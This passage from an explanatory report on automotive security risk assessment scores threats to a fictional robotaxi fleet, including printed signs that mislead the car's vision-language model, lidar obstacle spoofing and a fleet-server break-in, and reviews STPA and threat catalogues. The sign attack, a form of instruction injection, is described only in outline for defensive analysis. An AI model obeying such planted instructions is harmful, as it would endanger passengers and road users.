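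A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. In the standard's example matrix, as feasibility rises from very low to high, the risk value rises from 2 to 5 for a severe impact and from 1 to 4 for a major one.

| Threat | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
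| Misleading printed sign | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | Severe | 5 |
| Spoofed obstacle | 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 24 | Low | Major | 2 |
| Break-in to the fleet server | 17 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 26 | Very low | Severe | 2 |
| The same break-in, if AI saves time and skill | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | High | Severe | 5 |

The scores are judgements about an imaginary company. Those for the sign are based on a proficient attacker who spends up to a month testing wording on a similar model and knows something about the instructions the car's model receives. Researchers have not shown that such signs work on a commercial robotaxi. If the attacker needed six months and confidential information, the total would be 28 and the risk would fall from 5 to 2.

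For the obstacle, they assume an expert who copies a published method, builds a device to track the car, and finds a suitable place beside a straight road. They also assume the cars have an older lidar, because this attack path might not exist on newer lidars that vary their pulses. One more point would lower the threat's feasibility rating from low to very low.

### How far the server rating depends on assumptions

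The server's total falls from 26 to 10 if AI tools cut the work from six months to one and let a proficient attacker do what used to take an expert. The shorter time accounts for 13 of the 16 points. If the attack took a month but still needed an expert, the total would be 13, which also counts as highly feasible.

The scale also exaggerates some changes and hides others. An attack that takes five weeks gets the same 17 points as one that takes six months, so if AI cut the time from six months to two, the time score would not change. With a proficient attacker, the total would be 23, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3.

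Even the published point values vary. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) prints a scale that gives 10 points for up to six months, which would put the original server attack at 19, or medium. Another of the standard's example methods rates attacks only by where the attacker has to be. Any attack over a network gets a high rating, so the server break-in goes from very low to high, although the attacker, the server and the available tools are the same.

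An attack can also become easier without AI, because someone publishes it. Breier and Hou rate the use of an electromagnetic pulse to make a car computer accept unauthorised software. Developing the method scores 27 (very low feasibility). Once it is public, repeating it scores 11 (high) for an owner working on their own car, 15 (medium) for a workshop, and 21 (low) for a stranger who has to get into someone else's car. Breier and Hou also cite Greiner and colleagues, who report from inside the industry that analysts using the points reach inconsistent ratings, particularly because they interpret "window of opportunity" very differently.

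#### Evidence about AI and attack times

The fourth row of the table is a hypothesis, since no published test has measured how long it takes to break into a robotaxi fleet server with or without AI. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on industrial systems, and it is mixed. Dragos estimated that AI had saved the attacker a lot of time, while Forescout acknowledged that AI may have saved none in its own experiment. Both assessed only the writing of tools and exploits, which is one part of a break-in.

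A controlled trial could test the hypothesis. Expert and proficient testers would attack realistic copies of the server while staff defended them. The organisers would randomly choose which testers could use AI. The results would support the fourth row if proficient testers with AI regularly succeeded within a month and those without it did not. A single fast success would be weak evidence, because the tester might have been lucky or the server unusually badly protected.

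The six-month estimate also needs evidence. Shah and Curry broke into carmakers' customer services, which suggests that some servers are easier to attack than the table implies, although a robotaxi's driving commands may be better protected.

### Deciding what to do

Under the standard, a company can remove a risk's source, reduce the risk, share it through a contract or insurance, or accept it. In Breier and Hou's experience, companies commonly reduce risks rated 3 or higher. By that rule, the fictional company would reduce the risk from the printed sign and accept the risks from the other two threats, including the only one that can reach all 500 cars.

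**The printed sign.** The company could remove the risk by not letting the vision-language model affect the route, but the cars would handle roadworks worse. Alternatively, it could let the model's reading of a sign slow or stop the car but never lift a restriction, and have separate software brake for people. Feasibility would stay high because the sign would be just as easy to make. If the worst remaining outcome were a minor injury, the impact would fall to moderate and the risk to 3. That still meets the threshold, so the company would have to add another measure or justify accepting the remaining risk.

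**The spoofed obstacle.** Breier and Hou say that one attack path "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more time, expertise, knowledge, access or equipment. They developed the idea for car electronics, but it also applies here. Someone who wants a robotaxi to brake suddenly can throw a cardboard box in front of it instead of using a laser to spoof an obstacle. The company can't prevent this, because its cars have to brake for real objects. Protecting the lidar against false obstacles would therefore do little to prevent sudden braking. A laser does leave less evidence than a box, but the points don't measure that. The company could reasonably accept the laser risk, record its assumptions, and reconsider if someone publishes an easier method or one that also hides real obstacles.

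**The fleet server.** A very low feasibility rating implies that the server can resist attack, even if nobody has tested it. Breier and Hou propose giving a hardware component no credit for resistance until there is evidence of it, and the same rule makes sense for a server. Until testers have tried to break in, the company would rate the attack as if it took a month. The risk value would then be 5, which gives the company a reason to act.

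It could require a second employee, on a separate network, to approve any command to the whole fleet. If that made access "difficult", it would add 10 points. The attack in the table's last row would then score 20, which means low feasibility and a risk value of 3. This protection should hold up better than most if AI makes attackers faster, because it doesn't depend on the attack taking a long time. AI could still help an intruder deceive the second employee.

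These decisions protect a car only after someone turns them into working rules. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) reviews earlier work on such assessments and finds that this work stops at goals, requirements or design patterns, leaving the system's builder to write the actual settings. For example, "protect fleet commands" has to become a rule a computer can enforce, such as "reject any fleet-wide stop command that lacks two valid signatures".

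### What the ratings miss

#### Many cars at once

The impact scale has no level above severe, so an attack that could kill one person gets the same grade as one that could kill a hundred. Suppose a misleading sign has a 10% chance of causing one dangerous incident in a year, while a server break-in has a 0.1% chance but would endanger all 500 cars. The expected number of endangered cars is

sign: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1

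server: 0.001 × 500 = 0.5

On these invented figures, the server is five times as dangerous as the sign, although its risk value in the table is 2 and the sign's is 5. The standard lets companies add their own impact categories, so this company could add one for the number of cars a single attack can reach. Breier and Hou's method similarly requires stronger evidence when one successful attack exposes a secret that other vehicles share.

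#### Harm without an attack or a fault

An assessment that starts from attackers can miss events such as the San Francisco blackout. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers foreseeable misuse and dangers from a system that has not broken down but whose design or performance is inadequate for the situation. It leaves deliberate attacks to the security standards.

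Under ISO 21448, engineers look for the conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour. For the fictional fleet, one such condition is a power cut that makes hundreds of cars send help requests at once. The engineers would test the whole service, including the remote staff, under that load, and then change the design or restrict where the cars may drive. They also have to search for dangerous conditions that nobody has thought of yet, for example through long test drives and randomly varied simulations.

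#### Errors of a learned model

A neural network can miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume even though its code contains no bug. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, extends safety work to how developers choose training data, set requirements for a model, test it and monitor it in service. In the costume example, engineers would ask which kinds of clothing the training images lacked, how often the model misses people in such clothing, and whether radar or lidar would still trigger the brakes.

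Deliberate attacks on these models are also hard to score. *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied ISO/SAE 21434 to published camera attacks. It left out the time needed for an attack, because that factor did not suit attacks that exploit the physics of a camera, and replaced "window of opportunity" with the distance at which researchers had tested each attack. According to Breier and Hou, an earlier study by Schröder and Breier concluded that no single value can express the effort of attacking a learned driving model.

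### One unsafe command, analysed with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands in a system. Engineers diagram which parts control which others, then ask when each command could lead to harm. A command can cause harm if it is missing when needed, wrong for the situation, badly timed, stopped too soon, or applied too long.

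Take the fleet server's command to stop immediately:

- **Loss:** a train hits a robotaxi.
- **Hazard:** the robotaxi is standing on a level crossing.
- **Unsafe control action:** the fleet server orders the car to stop while it is on the crossing.
- **Possible causes:** an intruder sends the command, an employee selects the wrong district, the server software fails, or the server relies on an old position for the car.
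- **Safety constraint:** the car must clear the crossing before it carries out a remote stop command.

Old position data is an easily overlooked cause of location errors. At 10 m/s, a car whose last report is ten seconds old may be 100 metres from the position the server has for it.

The car can enforce the constraint with its own map and position, so the protection works whether the cause is an attack, a mistake or a fault. It could fail if an attacker also falsified the car's position. The designers also have to decide what the car does if traffic blocks the far side of the crossing. The car may have to wait until there is room on the far side before it enters.

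Engineers using STPA would also consider a stop command that reaches all 500 cars, because they would ask what happens to the streets as well as to each car. But STPA doesn't estimate how likely each cause is, so it can produce a long list of dangers with no order of priority. The company could use STPA to find dangerous commands and the ratings to help decide which causes to address first.

### Catalogues of threats

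Engineers who start from a blank page tend to list the attacks they already know. Catalogues can remind them of others. STRIDE, from Microsoft, is a checklist of six general kinds of threat: spoofing an identity, tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), disclosing information, denying service, and gaining privileges. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes the other three catalogues in the table.

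| Catalogue | What it covers | Robotaxi example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | General threats to each part or data flow in a diagram | Someone poses as a remote operator | How bad the harm is; methods specific to AI |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' methods against AI systems | A written sign redirects the vision-language model | Most attacks on brakes, wiring and other equipment |
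| ATT&CK for ICS | Attackers' methods in industrial control systems | An intruder falsifies the screens that monitor a depot's power supply | Most of what is specific to cars and roads |
| EMB3D | Threats to embedded devices, sorted by the device's features, with defences | A debugging port on the driving computer is still open | Misleading scenes; most of the fleet's office and cloud systems |

The company would need several of these frameworks. An engineer assessing the printed sign might use STRIDE to ask who could impersonate a road authority, while ATLAS covers instructions hidden in a model's input. EMB3D is more useful for the computer that runs the model. ATT&CK draws on attacks observed in the real world, so its entries are credible, but it may not include a new method until someone has used it.

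*Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) connects the steps of ISO/SAE 21434 to STRIDE and to CAPEC, another catalogue of attack methods, so that engineers can trace each threat to a known technique. This makes assessments more consistent, but it doesn't cover attacks missing from the catalogues. One study of car-security assessments, cited in *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology*, described the available threat catalogues as unsatisfactory and the assessment process as labour-intensive.

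### How well threat models predict attacks

*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested two threat-modelling tools on two web applications that other developers had deliberately built with flaws. The tools received only descriptions and diagrams of the applications. An expert then checked how many of the 70 known flaws each tool's threats covered. Microsoft's tool, which is based on STRIDE, covered 39. The researchers' own tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, covered 65 in its best configuration.

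The largest difference was in an AI customer-support function, where Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws and the best versions of the researchers' tool found them all. This suggests that a general checklist is a poor guide to the AI parts of a robotaxi. The comparison somewhat favours the researchers' tool, because its best result for one application combined two sets of output and the score did not penalise irrelevant threats. GPT-5 might also have seen the applications in training, although the researchers renamed them to reduce that risk.

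People using STRIDE also miss threats. In a 2015 study by Riccardo Scandariato and colleagues, students reported few incorrect threats but overlooked many real ones. Changing how people apply the checklist may not help much. In an experiment described in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), teams who applied STRIDE to each interaction between parts of a system did better than teams who applied it to each part, but the difference was not statistically significant.

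For vehicles, Breier and Hou examined ten successful attacks on car components, published between 2008 and 2025. Two of the standard's three example methods would have rated all ten as very low in feasibility, because each required physical access to a component. One of those methods uses the formula

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

where V stands for where the attacker has to be, C for the attack's complexity, P for the privileges needed, and U for whether a user has to do something. Physical access sets V at 0.20. Even with the easiest values for everything else, E is 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. An unlocked debugging port and a well-protected security chip therefore get the same rating.

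Researchers carried out all ten attacks on equipment in their possession, so the results do not show that criminals would attempt them. Breier and Hou also chose only successful attacks, so their sample can reveal threats that a method underrates but not threats that it overrates. Their own method would have required evidence of resistance for all ten if the impact was at least major, but they designed it with such attacks in mind.

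None of these studies compares a threat model written before a vehicle went into service with the attacks that followed. A robotaxi company could begin to make this comparison by keeping dated copies of its assessments and checking after each incident whether it had listed the threat and how it had rated it. Approval authorities could do the same across many manufacturers, since they already receive the original assessments and yearly reports of new attacks under Regulation 155.
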